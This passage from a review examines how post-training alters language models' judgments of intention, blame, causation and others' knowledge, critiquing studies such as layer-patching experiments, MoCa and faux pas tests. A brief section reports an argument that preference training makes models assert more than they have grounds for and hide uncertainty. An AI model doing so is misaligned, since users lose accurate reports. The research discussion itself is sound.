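Tuning then changed these directions differently in each model. It made care stand out more in Llama-3.1-8B and sanctity in Mistral-7B, but made all five concerns harder to tell apart in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Yu and colleagues conclude that post-training rewires a moral structure that the base model already has. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) is consistent with this. It measured how much each attention head, a small component of a network layer, affected a model's output on moral prompts. The pattern across heads was very similar in base and tuned versions, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. In the smaller models, tuning mainly changed the overall size of the effects. It nearly halved them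 in Llama-3.2-1B, even though it widened that model's side-effect gap.

Neither study measured judgments of intention, and a model can recognize that a story is about harm without judging the harm intentional. Still, the studies make it less likely that tuning taught the models to tell harm from help. Tuning probably changed how they use that distinction when asked for a rating.

*Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) compared base and tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and found that tuning made the internal direction for attributing minds to things more opposed to the direction for safety. Tuning had no significant effect on the direction for *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others believe and want. This doesn't prove that tuning leaves theory of mind unchanged, but if it does, the higher ratings in Raimondi and colleagues' experiment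 probably don't come from a new understanding of what Bill believed or wanted.

The question format could also have distorted the tuned models' ratings. The prompt that Raimondi and colleagues print is plain text without a chat template. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) found that leaving out the template produced spurious differences between moral judgment and action in models tuned with two recipes from the research institute Ai2, but not in a model tuned by Meta. The problem therefore seems to depend on who did the tuning. This is mildly reassuring about the results for Meta's Llama but leaves the Gemma and Mistral results open to doubt. Repeating the experiment with templates would take little effort.

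### Replacing part of a tuned model with its base model

Raimondi and colleagues also looked for where the asymmetry arises in the tuned models. Each model consists of a stack of layers, 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the *residual stream*. Each layer takes in this list, adds to its numbers, and passes it to the next layer. After the last layer, the model converts the list into probabilities for the next token.

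The experimenters first averaged the residual streams for harmful and helpful scenarios at each layer and took the difference. In the base models the difference was small throughout. In the tuned models it was large in the middle and later layers. This shows where the two kinds of scenario diverge but not whether the divergence affects the ratings, so they went on to an experiment called *layer patching*:

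1. Run a scenario through the base model and record its residual stream after a chosen layer.
2. Run the same scenario through the tuned model, and at the same layer replace the tuned model's residual stream with the recorded one.
3. Let the remaining layers of the tuned model finish the computation and produce a rating.
4. Do this for all 80 scenarios and calculate the gap between harm and help.
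5. Repeat the procedure for every other layer.

They then report the smallest gap for each of the three main models: 0.00 in Llama-3.1-8B (down from 1.60), 0.00 in Mistral-7B (down from 1.67) and 0.03 in Gemma-2-9B (down from 3.83). They conclude that the bias sits in a specific set of layers and that patching one critical layer is enough to remove it.

The second part of this conclusion doesn't follow from the procedure as they describe it. The residual stream after layer 20 contains everything that layers 1 to 20 have added. Replacing it with the base model's therefore creates a hybrid of the base model's bottom 20 layers and the tuned model's top 12. Patching at the last layer leaves nothing of the tuned model except the final conversion into probabilities, so the gap should be close to the base model's own, which was 0.24 in Llama-3.1-8B. Patching at some layer was therefore almost certain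 to remove most of the effect, wherever in the network tuning had produced it.

Measuring how the gap changes as the patch moves to higher layers would help clarify what "localised in one layer" could mean. If the gap stayed near 1.60 with a patch at any layer up to the 16th but fell sharply with a patch at the 17th, this would show that the tuned version of layer 17 makes a difference when all the layers below it come from the base model. It wouldn't show that replacing layer 17 alone would remove the effect from an otherwise tuned model, because the tuned layers below might compensate. Testing that would require replacing only what layer 17 adds to the residual stream and keeping the rest. Patching in the other direction could also show whether the tuned model's residual stream makes the base model rate harm as more intentional.

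The gaps of 0.00 are suspicious too. The base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B had gaps of 0.24 and 0.51, so both hybrids were less sensitive to the difference between harm and help than either of the models they were made from. This may be partly because the experimenters calculated a gap for every layer and picked the smallest. But a hybrid can also malfunction, because its upper layers receive a residual stream they weren't trained on. If it then gives every scenario the same rating, its gap will be exactly zero, which would look like a complete removal of the bias. The patched models' separate averages for harm and help, and the spread of their ratings, would show whether this happened.

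Testing patched models on standard benchmarks can rule out a general breakdown, but it can't establish that patching removed only the bias. Base models do well on many benchmarks, so a patched model that is mostly base model should too. The fair test compares the patched model with both the base model and the tuned model. If the patched model scores about as well as the base model and worse than the tuned one, patching has undone part of the tuning in general, and the side-effect effect disappeared along with it. The experiment does support the more modest claim that the gap in the tuned models depends on changes that tuning made to the network's internal computation, and not only on the last step from that computation to a number.

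### Commercial chatbots and the chairman

Almeida and colleagues gave the original chairman story to four tuned models: OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini Pro, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 and Meta's Llama 2 Chat. It was the first of eight psychology experiments they repeated with these models; the others covered subjects including causation, deception, consent and the interpretation of rules. They tested no base model, so their results show only how these chatbots differed from people in 2023.

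For each experiment they collected about 100 responses per model, or 200 in one case, and compared them with data from human participants. They told the models to reply with a number and no explanation, and used fairly high temperatures to see the range of each model's answers. They then ran the original statistical analysis on the human and model responses together to see whether the experimental manipulation affected the models differently from people. They also compared how much the answers varied within each condition.

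For the chairman story, each model first rated how much blame or praise the chairman deserved, then answered whether he had acted intentionally. On every run, GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 2.1 answered that he harmed the environment intentionally in one version and did not help it intentionally in the other. Llama 2 Chat showed the same pattern, but far less consistently. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between the story's version and the answer was 1.00 for the first three models and 0.39 for Llama 2 Chat.

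These three models exaggerate the effect much more relative to Knobe's original participants, of whom 82% called the harm intentional and 23% the help, than relative to the German survey, where the figures were 90.5% and 7.5%. In both cases they give the majority's answer and leave out the minority's. They may also have learned the story and its published results from their training text. Raimondi and colleagues' scenarios are less well known, and the tuned models' answers to them vary more, with gaps ranging from half to twice the human size.

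The tuned model is also told to reply only with a number, so it can't explain the difference between what the chairman foresaw and what he aimed at, as it might in a longer answer. The experiment measures which answer the model picks when it has to choose. The model could pick the same answer every time and still give a far more qualified one to a user who asked the question in conversation.

### Blame and praise

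Three of the four models, GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 Chat, gave the chairman more blame for the harm and more praise for the help than people did. The models' blame ratings varied much less than people's, with an average standard deviation of 0.30 compared with 1.32. Praise ratings also varied less than people's for every model except Gemini Pro.

*Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) reports more extreme results for GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model. It gave the harming chairman the highest possible blame on every run and the helping chairman the highest possible praise on 516 of 520 runs. Knobe's participants, by contrast, gave the helping agents little praise, presumably because someone who doesn't care about the environment deserves little credit for helping it. GPT-3.5's ratings are what one would expect if it judged the chairman by what happened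 to the environment and ignored his attitude.

Claude 2.1 gave the helping chairman a praise rating of exactly 3 on every run, and its blame and praise ratings differed much less than those of people or the other models. Yet its answers about intention separated the two stories perfectly. This is some evidence against extending to language models Knobe's suggestion that the difference between blame and praise explains the difference in intention. If it did, the model with the smallest difference between blame and praise should also have had the smallest difference in intention. The evidence is limited to one story and four models, however, and three of the four already showed the largest difference the yes-or-no question allowed.

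When Ngo and colleagues compared two possible orders of judgment in people, their data fitted the idea that blame raises ratings of intention better than the idea that intention raises blame. Post-training may similarly make models more condemning first, which could then explain their higher ratings of intention. Raimondi and colleagues couldn't test this with their six pairs of models because they didn't ask the models about blame. Adding a blame question to the same 80 scenarios would show whether blame and ratings of intention rise together.

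### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

The chairman story involves only side effects, and a model could give the expected answer to the harmful version by calling every harm intentional. In *Off The Rails*, Fränken, Khawaja and colleagues (2023) tested a distinction that such a model would miss, between harm that serves as a means to an end and harm that is only a side effect. An urban planner who must demolish a historic building to make room for a hospital uses the harm as a means. For a conservationist whose observation towers will damage a habitat, the harm is a side effect, because the towers would serve their purpose just as well if the habitat were unharmed.

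GPT-4 wrote 50 scenarios, each in eight versions. The versions differed in whether the harm was a means or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether the agent brought it about or failed to prevent it. One hundred people read versions of ten of these scenarios and rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the agent intended the negative outcome. GPT-4 and Claude 2 rated them too, at temperature 0.

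People's ratings were 0.33 points higher when the harm was a means than when it was a side effect, and 0.13 points higher when it was avoidable than when it would have happened anyway. When the experimenters asked GPT-4 to reason step by step before answering, its ratings differed in the same directions, but by larger amounts (0.85 and 0.75 points). Claude 2's ratings showed no clear pattern. The study again included no base model, and GPT-4 had written the scenarios it rated.

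Five members of the laboratory rated the harms that served as means as more severe (4.1 out of 5 on average) than the side effects (2.8). One of the means was the killing of a child. People see more intention behind harmful side effects than helpful ones (the side-effect effect), so they may also see more behind a terrible harm than a mild one, and GPT-4 may do the same. When Fränken and colleagues adjusted for severity, the difference in people's ratings hardly changed (0.31 points), while GPT-4's shrank to 0.65, with a margin of error extending almost to zero. GPT-4 may therefore have been responding partly to how bad the outcome was.

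They asked whether the agent *intended* the outcome, whereas the other experiments asked whether the agent brought it about *intentionally*. Many people who say that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally would hesitate to say that he intended to harm it. So GPT-4's low ratings for side effects here are compatible with its unanimous "yes" to the chairman story, and comparisons of base and tuned models should include both questions.

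### Blame in newer models

More recent work on blame mostly uses scenarios other than Knobe's chairman story. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) has human annotators rate the blame a person in a social scenario deserves as none, low, medium or high. The instructions tell them to consider whether the person acted intentionally, knowingly and voluntarily, and whether there are excuses. These labels are useful for checking whether a model can apply a standard of blame, but less useful for finding out whether it blames as people do, because the annotators, unlike the people Knobe questioned in a park, were told what should count.

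*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) looked at how emotion affects blame in models that can reason at length before they answer. In people, anger about one thing tends to increase blame and punishment for something unrelated. The experimenters gave models scenarios about negligence, many about traffic safety, and asked how far they agreed that the person deserved blame and punishment. They induced "anger" either through the prompt or by steering the model's internal activity. With reasoning switched on, steering tended to increase blame and punishment, as anger does in people. With reasoning switched off, the increase shrank in some models, vanished in others, and sometimes turned into a decrease. Versions of Ai2's Olmo 3 hardly reacted to an angry prompt but reacted strongly to steering.

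The same tuned model can respond to the same scenario differently depending on whether it reasons first, which complicates any future comparison of blame before and after post-training. A base model has no such setting, so comparing it with a tuned model that reasons at length would measure the effect of the reasoning along with everything else that tuning changed. To separate these effects, an experimenter would need to test the tuned model both with and without reasoning.

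## Does tuning change what models pick out as the cause?

Preference training seems to have made models' answers about causes more extreme without clearly bringing them closer to people's. Tuned models, like people, tend to pick out the rule-breaker as the cause, but some also do so in stories where people do the opposite. The evidence is thinner than for intention, where some experiments directly compare six base models with their tuned versions. The main early study on causes compares two tuned OpenAI models, one with preference training and one without, and most later work compares tuned models with people.

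### Before and after preference training

Nie and colleagues took the 144 causal stories in MoCa from 20 cognitive science papers. Most people answered yes for 48 of the stories and no for 50, and people were split on the other 46. Nie and colleagues asked a range of language models the same questions, without worked examples, and did the same with their 62 stories about moral permissibility.

Two of the models allow a rough before-and-after comparison: text-davinci-002, which had instruction tuning, and text-davinci-003, which had RLHF as well.

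| Measure | Causes: davinci-002 | Causes: davinci-003 | Permissibility: davinci-002 | Permissibility: davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (higher is closer) | 37.8% | 41.3% | 32.3% | 20.2% |
| Area under the curve (higher is closer) | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Mean absolute error (lower is closer) | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Cross-entropy (lower is closer) | 0.72 | 1.39 | 0.74 | 2.61 |

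Here, a model agrees with people when it gives the same answer they did, which can be "yes", "no" or "split". The *area under the curve* leaves out the split stories and is the chance that the model gives "yes" a higher probability in a randomly chosen story where most people said yes than in a randomly chosen story where most said no, so guessing scores 0.5.

Agreement with people about causes rose by 3.5 percentage points, which is well within the margin of error of 5.6 points on each figure. Neither model did much better than answering "no" every time, which would match people on 50 of the 144 stories, or 34.7%. The human categories are also uncertain, because each story's category is based on only 25 answers. If the population is evenly split on a story, there is nearly a one-in-four chance that 25 people will split unevenly enough for it to count as a clear yes or no.

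The other measures suggest that confidence rose faster than accuracy between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. The later model was slightly better at telling "yes" stories from "no" stories, yet its probabilities were further from people's. The cross-entropies are consistent with this, corresponding to a typical probability for people's answer of about 49% in text-davinci-002 and 25% in text-davinci-003.

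But a model can have a low error without judging well. A much smaller OpenAI model, GPT3-babbage, had nearly the same error and cross-entropy on causes as text-davinci-002 (0.33 and 0.74), but its area under the curve was 0.47, so it could not tell the two kinds of story apart. Text-davinci-003 may have done worse on error and cross-entropy partly because it stopped giving middling answers, which score well on both.

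That excuse doesn't apply to permissibility, where text-davinci-003 was worse on every measure. Its mean absolute error was 0.51, while a model that always answered 50/50 would have an error of at most 0.50.

Nie and colleagues write in their summary of contributions that RLHF leads to better alignment with human judgments. In their results section they write, more accurately, that it seems to increase alignment on causes and decrease it on permissibility. Even the increase on causes depends on which measure one prefers. Neither of the two models compared is a base model, so the comparison leaves out the effect of instruction tuning.

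### Which details change the answer?

Overall agreement doesn't show which features of a story affect a model's answers. Nie and colleagues therefore had two experts label each story for six factors, including whether the event was normal or abnormal, whether the relevant norm was prescriptive or statistical, and whether the event was an action or an omission. They then calculated an *average marginal component effect* for each factor, which is the average share of "yes" answers in stories with a given feature minus the average share in stories without it.

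Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three stories about abnormal events, and 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 in three stories about normal ones. The averages are 0.7 and 0.4, so the component effect of abnormality is 0.3. People were about 25 percentage points more likely to call an event a cause if it was abnormal, an effect of about 0.25.

Text-davinci-003 favoured abnormal events as causes more strongly than people or any other model did. The smallest models did not favour them. If preference training produced the difference between the two davinci models, it exaggerated a human tendency, much as tuning exaggerated the side-effect effect in the larger Gemma models.

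The type of norm also made a difference. People were more inclined to say yes in stories about rules than in stories about what usually happens, and so were text-davinci-002, GPT-4 and an early version of Claude. Text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT strongly tended the other way. Nie and colleagues conclude that a model's tendencies can change with the training method. But GPT-4 and Claude had also been through RLHF, so RLHF can't cause this reversal in general. The reversal may come from something particular to the data OpenAI used for text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT.

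The calculation behind this result compares all the stories that involve a statistical norm with all those that involve a prescriptive one, whether or not the event violated the norm. It therefore doesn't establish that text-davinci-003 gives more weight to unusual events than to broken rules. A model that said yes to most stories about light switches, including those in which the switch worked as usual, would appear to favour statistical norms. To measure the weight a model gives to each kind of norm, one would have to calculate the effect of abnormality separately for each kind.

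More generally, the estimated component effects may be biased, as Nie and colleagues acknowledge. Such estimates are reliable when experimenters assign features to stories at random, but these stories come from experiments with different purposes. If the stories about abnormal events also happen to contain more actions and fewer omissions, the estimate for each feature will include some of the other's effect.

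To check whether models had simply misread the stories, Nie and colleagues asked four models to each explain ten of their answers that had departed from people's judgments about causes. A small model, text-curie-001, got the facts of the story wrong in eight of its ten explanations. Claude and GPT-3.5 did so in two each, and GPT-4 in none. In another test, text-davinci-002 saw a few examples and then labeled passages from the stories. It correctly identified the type of norm 97% of the time, and whether an event was normal or abnormal 80% of the time. Always choosing the more common label would have scored 76% and 51%. So the larger models could usually tell that Billy had broken a rule, and the difference was in how much this affected their answer about who broke the horse.

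### When either cause would have been enough

A better way to study norms is to change one thing at a time within the same story. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017) did this in *Normality and actual causal strength* to test their necessity/sufficiency model. In one of their stories, a boss tells Suzy to arrive at nine o'clock and tells Billy to stay away. Both turn up at nine, and a motion detector goes off. In one version, the detector reacts only when more than one person is in the room, so Billy and Suzy are *joint causes*. In another, one person is enough to set it off, so they are *separate causes*.

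The model predicts that breaking a rule makes Billy more of a cause when both causes are needed, and less of one when either is enough on its own. In the second case, if we imagine that Billy stays away, as he should have, Suzy still sets off the detector, so his arrival isn't necessary. If we imagine that he comes, his arrival is sufficient whatever Suzy does. His causal strength is therefore the probability of imagining that he comes. With the same illustrative probabilities as for the broken horse, it falls from 0.8 to 0.2 when the boss forbids him to come.

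Icard and colleagues asked each person to read one version of one of four stories and rate from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that Billy caused the outcome. They analysed 426 people's answers. With joint causes, Billy's average rating was 5.61 if he broke a rule and 3.37 if he didn't. With separate causes, it was 3.25 if he broke a rule and 4.18 if he didn't. Icard and colleagues call the lower rating for rule-breaking with separate causes *abnormal deflation*.

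This result is hard to explain if people call Billy a cause because they want to blame him. He is just as disobedient in both versions, so the desire to blame him should raise his rating in both.

A second experiment, with 370 people and new stories, replaced the broken rules with statistically unusual events. The pattern was the same, but with joint causes, statistical abnormality raised the average rating by only 1.00 point, compared with 2.24 points for rule-breaking. Icard and colleagues also describe a study in which the two kinds of norm conflicted. Administrative assistants were allowed to take pens but never did, while professors were forbidden to take them but always did. People still tended to say that the professor caused the shortage and the assistant didn't. Giving this story to text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 would have tested directly whether preference training made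 unusual behaviour matter more than broken rules.

Almeida and colleagues repeated the experiment on rule-breaking with GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 Chat. With joint causes, all four models gave Billy a higher rating if he broke a rule, although Claude's increase may have been due to chance. With separate causes, the effect differed between models. The table gives the effect of rule-breaking as the difference in average ratings divided by their standard deviation, so a negative number means deflation. The figure for people is a rough calculation from Icard and colleagues' published averages. The last column gives the correlation between the model's average ratings and people's across all 16 combinations of story, causal structure and rule-breaking.

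| | Effect of rule-breaking with separate causes | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.47 | |
| Claude 2.1 | −0.48 | −0.01 |
| Llama 2 Chat | −0.33 | 0.40 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4 | 1.20 | 0.68 |

GPT-4's ratings correlated best with people's, but they also moved furthest in the wrong direction. Claude's effect nearly matched the human effect, though its ratings didn't correlate with people's at all.

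One reason is that each model gave only about 100 responses, or roughly six per combination, so Claude's averages are noisy. The deflation in Claude and Llama is uncertain for the same reason, and both margins of error include zero. The other reason is that GPT-4 chose 4, the midpoint of the scale, whenever nobody broke a rule. It gave higher ratings when Billy broke a rule, especially with joint causes, which is also the combination that people rated highest. That one similarity probably accounts for much of the correlation.

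GPT-4 and Gemini Pro thus roughly fit the desire-to-blame theory, which wrongly predicts the same behaviour in people. Almeida and colleagues suggest that moral considerations may affect these models' causal judgments more than people's, or that the models may be less sensitive to whether both causes were needed. GPT-4 was somewhat sensitive to this, since rule-breaking had a larger effect on its judgments when both causes were needed. Familiarity may also have contributed, because the models' training text probably contains far more about people picking out rule-breakers as causes than about the exception, which psychologists began writing about much later.

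These experiments don't show that post-training is responsible. All four models had been post-trained, yet the direction of the effect still differed among them. If post-training does matter here, its influence must depend on how the developer carried it out or on the base model. This would be easiest to test with Llama 2, because Meta released the base model too.

### Credit and blame in a team

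People's answers about causes depend on what would have happened otherwise. If some tuned models give such alternatives less weight, that should also affect how they assign responsibility. Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, using a fictional game show in which two contestants try to lift a box.

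Each contestant's strength is the greatest force they could exert, and their effort is the percentage of that force they do exert. The pair succeed if the forces they exert add up to at least the weight of the box. In each of 55 scenarios, the two contestants were equal in strength, in effort or in the force they exerted. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4 then rated from 0 to 10 how much credit each deserved for a success, or how much blame for a failure.

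In one scenario, the box weighs 5 and both contestants have a strength of 5. The first makes 20% effort and the second 60%, so they exert forces of 1 and 3 and fail to lift it. They would have succeeded if the first had raised her effort to 40% or the second had raised his to 80%. On one theory that Xiang and colleagues tested, a contestant deserves more blame when a larger share of the greater efforts they could have made would have been enough. That share is about three-quarters for the first contestant and about half for the second, so the first deserves more blame. She also deserves more blame if blame depends on how hard each tried or how much force each exerted.

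The theories make different predictions when a strong and a weak contestant exert equal effort or equal force. When the two tried equally hard, people gave them similar credit or blame, but the models gave the stronger one more credit and the weaker one more blame. When they exerted equal force, people gave more credit to the weaker contestant, who had tried harder, and more blame to the stronger one, who had held back. The models gave the two about the same credit or blame.

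People's ratings closely matched predictions based on both actual effort and what would have changed with more or less effort, with correlations of 0.92 for blame and 0.90 for credit. Force alone was the best overall predictor of all three models' ratings, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.82. In a second experiment, in which the models handed out bonuses, force again best predicted the models' decisions, while effort best predicted people's.

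GPT-4's credit ratings nevertheless had a correlation of 0.90 with people's. This doesn't show that GPT-4 assigns credit as people do, because it was giving credit for something else that usually goes along with effort. The difference showed in its blame ratings, which had a correlation of only 0.46 with people's.

Xiang and colleagues suggest that text from the internet may emphasise results over effort, in which case the difference would already be present in the base model. It could equally come from post-training, if raters prefer answers that stick to measurable contributions. We can't tell which, because the three models tested all came from one company and none was a base model. The format may also have encouraged the models to use force, since the prompt gave force as a number but left them to work out what a different effort would have achieved.

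### Scores on the BIG-bench stories

BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, includes a causal judgment task that drew on an earlier version of MoCa's stories. A widely used selection of its harder tasks, BIG-Bench Hard, contains 187 of these questions. Despite the name, 46 of them are about whether somebody acted intentionally. Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, report separate scores for the two kinds of question:

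| | Causation (141 questions) | Intention (46 questions) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | | | 69.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.5% | 77.6% | 69.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 65.3% | 80.4% | 69.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.9% | 77.8% | 68.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.2% | 73.0% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4 | 62.5% | 80.2% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 54.9% | 85.2% | 62.4% |

All six are tuned models. GPT-4o did best on intention and worst on causation, where it was only slightly better than chance. So a model can agree with the majority about what people do on purpose but not about what they cause. The intention column is based on only 46 questions, so differences of a few points there mean little.

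Four of the models score about as well as a person on judging causes and intentions, where an answer counts as correct if it matches the majority's, whether people were unanimous or split 51 to 49. This is why the average person gets only about 70%. If the people who took the test resembled those who supplied the labels, the typical majority was only about 70% too. A model that reproduced the human response distribution perfectly and drew each answer from it at random would then also score about 70%, while a model that always gave the majority's answer would score 100% despite representing nobody in the minority. A higher score on this test can therefore go with a less accurate picture of human opinion.

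The wording creates another difficulty because it asks models to predict what people would say. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* quotes a typical question about a machine that short-circuits when two wires touch the battery, only one of which is supposed to. The question asks how "a typical person" would answer. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a more difficult successor, likewise tells models to give the answer that most people would. A tuned model could correctly predict that most people would name the misplaced wire, but say that both wires caused the short circuit when asked for its own judgment. To find out whether tuning changes the model's own judgments, an experimenter would have to ask for both its prediction and its own answer.

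Even predicting which cause people would pick isn't easy for models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash answered only 45% of the causal judgment questions in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* correctly. Its answers sometimes didn't reflect that people are more likely to call something a cause if it is unusual or breaks a rule.

Zhang and colleagues tried to improve models' answers by having them list the events in a story and note whether each was necessary, sufficient, abnormal or intended. Fixed rules drawn from the psychological literature then turned these notes into an answer. This raised GPT-4o's score on causation from 54.9% to 70.5%. Like the labelling test in MoCa, this result suggests that models can identify the relevant details but don't combine them as people do. However, the gain may overstate how well the method works in general, since Zhang and colleagues designed the rules for just this kind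 of story.

They also built a larger test of 1,093 questions, mostly by having GPT-4o rewrite existing stories. DeepSeek made its chat model V3 and its reasoning model R1 from the same base model, so comparing them helps show the effect of post-training. R1 scored 57.1% and V3 scored 63.5%. Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 55.0%, while Qwen2.5-32B scored 62.7%. Training a model to reason at length may therefore move its causal judgments away from the majority's. Asking ordinary chat models to think step by step made no consistent difference, although it brought some models closer to people in the probabilistic tasks of *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026).

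The gap of six to eight points is less certain than it would be with 1,093 independent questions. Most of the questions are rewrites of 155 stories, six for each story, and a model that gets one version wrong will probably get others wrong too. The rewrites also keep the majority answer from the original story, which assumes that people would answer the same way if the setting changed.

*Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a direct test of base models. It tested 28 models on the BIG-Bench Hard questions as part of a much larger set of causal tasks. The models included the base and chat versions of Llama 2 70B, and OpenAI's original davinci model and its tuned successors. Across all the tasks, instruction tuning made little difference, and RLHF had both good and bad effects. But many of the 46 kinds of task were exercises in statistics or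 formal causal inference, so an average over all of them could easily hide a large change in how models judge Billy and Suzy.

Measuring accuracy would also fail to detect a change like the one from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003, where answers became more extreme but agreement with people hardly changed. To detect such a change in a matched pair, researchers would need each model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" and the share of people who gave each answer. Nie and colleagues have released their stories, and anyone can run both versions of Llama 2 70B, so this experiment would need few resources.

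## Do tuned models hedge about what people knew and whether deception is wrong?

Two studies tested GPT-4 in 2023. In one, it often declined to say what a character in a story knew. In the other, it gave almost the same verdict every time on whether deceiving someone would be forbidden or allowed. Post-training may explain both results, but neither study tested a base model, and another chatbot trained on human preferences did not show the same caution. The studies also used different question formats, which probably accounts for much of the difference between their results.

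### Did Lisa know the curtains were new?

In a *faux pas* story, someone says something hurtful without realizing it. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) used one in which Jill moves house and puts up curtains she has just bought. Her best friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will get new ones. The experimenters asked whether anyone had said something they shouldn't have, what it was, and whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new. Only "no" counted as correct for the last question, because the remark is a faux pas only if Lisa didn't know.

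The researchers gave stories like this to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, in 15 separate sessions each, and to 51 people. GPT-4 scored well below people and GPT-3.5 got almost everything wrong, while Llama 2 Chat had a perfect score in all but one session. But in the study's other four tests, which covered false beliefs, irony, hints and short stories about lies and other indirect speech, GPT-4 did at least as well as people and Llama 2 Chat was the weakest of the three models.

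The GPT models recognized that Jill would be hurt. In nearly all their errors, they said the story didn't give enough information about what Lisa knew. Only two of 349 responses said that the speaker did know.

Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. GPT-4 might be unable to infer what Lisa knew. It might infer several possibilities but be unable to rank them. Or it might identify the most likely possibility but not commit to it, which they call *hyperconservatism*. They then asked the models whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or that she didn't. GPT-4 answered correctly every time. GPT-3.5 also improved greatly, but still missed the faux pas in about 9% of cases. These results favour hyperconservatism, since a model that couldn't make the inference or rank the possibilities should have failed the new question as well.

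However, "she didn't know" was the right answer to every story, so a model that always gave that answer would also get a perfect score. The experimenters therefore wrote six new stories in three versions each. In one version the speaker's remark suggested that she didn't know the relevant fact, in another it suggested that she did, and in the third it suggested neither. They asked 900 people about one version each, and gave every version to each model 15 times. The table shows how often the answer was that one couldn't tell which was more likely.

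| | Remark suggests ignorance | Neutral | Remark suggests knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4% | 9% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 47% | 19% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When GPT-4 gave a definite answer, its answers shifted with the story in the same direction as people's. Llama 2 Chat's answers hardly differed between the neutral stories and those suggesting that the speaker knew. It also reported an offensive remark in every story, including those without one. It therefore probably scored near-perfectly on the original test because it tends to answer that the speaker didn't know.

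GPT-4's caution may not have been a mistake. If a story gives no clue either way, "I can't tell" is the best-supported answer, and GPT-4 gave it far more often than people, most of whom guessed. GPT-4 was more clearly overcautious when the remark suggested knowledge. It gave an unsure answer 17 times out of 90, and no human participant did. But the 90 answers cover only six stories, so a single story that always drew an unsure answer could account for 15 of the 17.

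The original question is also ambiguous. "Did Lisa know?" can be about what the text establishes or what a sensible reader would conclude. GPT-4's answer is correct in the first sense, but people who take this test usually adopt the second. Its answers were hedged, unlike most people's, and arguably better, if the standard is to claim no more than the evidence supports.

### Did training against unfounded claims cause the caution?

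OpenAI trained its GPT models to produce fewer *hallucinations*, which are made-up details presented as fact. Strachan and colleagues suggest that this training may explain the caution, because saying that Lisa didn't know asserts something the story never states. They also cite evidence that GPT models have become less likely over time to answer questions of opinion.

This is plausible but untested. The base model of GPT-4 might also have continued the curtains story with a remark that it was unclear what Lisa knew. Instruction tuning could produce the same habit without any training against hallucination, if its examples include reading-comprehension questions that can't be answered from the passage and the correct response is to point that out. Distinguishing these possibilities would require asking the model about Lisa after each stage of training.

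Llama 2 Chat is evidence against the broader claim that preference training makes models cautious about what others know. Meta trained it with RLHF too, yet its answers expressed no uncertainty in the control experiment. That result isn't decisive alone, because GPT-3.5 didn't hedge there either, although it had hedged heavily on the original question. Llama 2 Chat's results on the original question are stronger evidence, because it gave definite answers there as well. Still, a model that attributes ignorance regardless of the story may have no uncertainty to express. The results show that RLHF doesn't always produce hedging, but they leave open whether OpenAI's version did.

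*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that preference training should have the opposite effect, because RLHF rewards fluent, satisfying answers and so encourages models to assert more than they have grounds for and to hide their uncertainty. This is a conceptual argument about incentives, not an experimental result. Both effects could be real if raters penalize invented facts in some kinds of question and unhelpful vagueness in others. But if preference training can explain both caution and overconfidence, finding either one in a tuned model is weak evidence that preference training caused it.

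### Later tests of faux pas

GPT-4 did much better when experimenters told it to commit to an answer. In *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models*, Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the adult version of the faux pas test in English and German. They told the models to choose the single most likely answer, be brief, and put themselves in the characters' shoes. GPT-4 scored 92% in both languages, close to the 95% adults scored in an earlier study and far above the roughly 60% GPT-4 scored in Strachan and colleagues' study. The experimenters collected these answers in November 2023, so they don't show what current models do.

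The two GPT-4 scores aren't directly comparable. Strachan and colleagues based theirs on the question about the speaker's knowledge, while Holl-Etten and colleagues scored six questions per story, only one of them about what the speaker knew or remembered. A model that failed that question every time and got the rest right would still score 83%. GPT-4 scored exactly 83% in both languages on two of the nine stories, but the published scores don't show which questions it lost points on.

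Holl-Etten and colleagues also counted words such as "maybe" separately from scoring correctness. GPT-4 used them in 42% of its German answers and about 36% of its English ones, compared with about 35% and 30% for GPT-3.5. So GPT-4 could give the expected answer and still qualify it, which is a much milder form of hedging than declining to answer. The hedging that Strachan and colleagues found was mostly the stronger kind, because GPT-4's score barely improved when they rescored their data to credit uncertain answers that included the right explanation.

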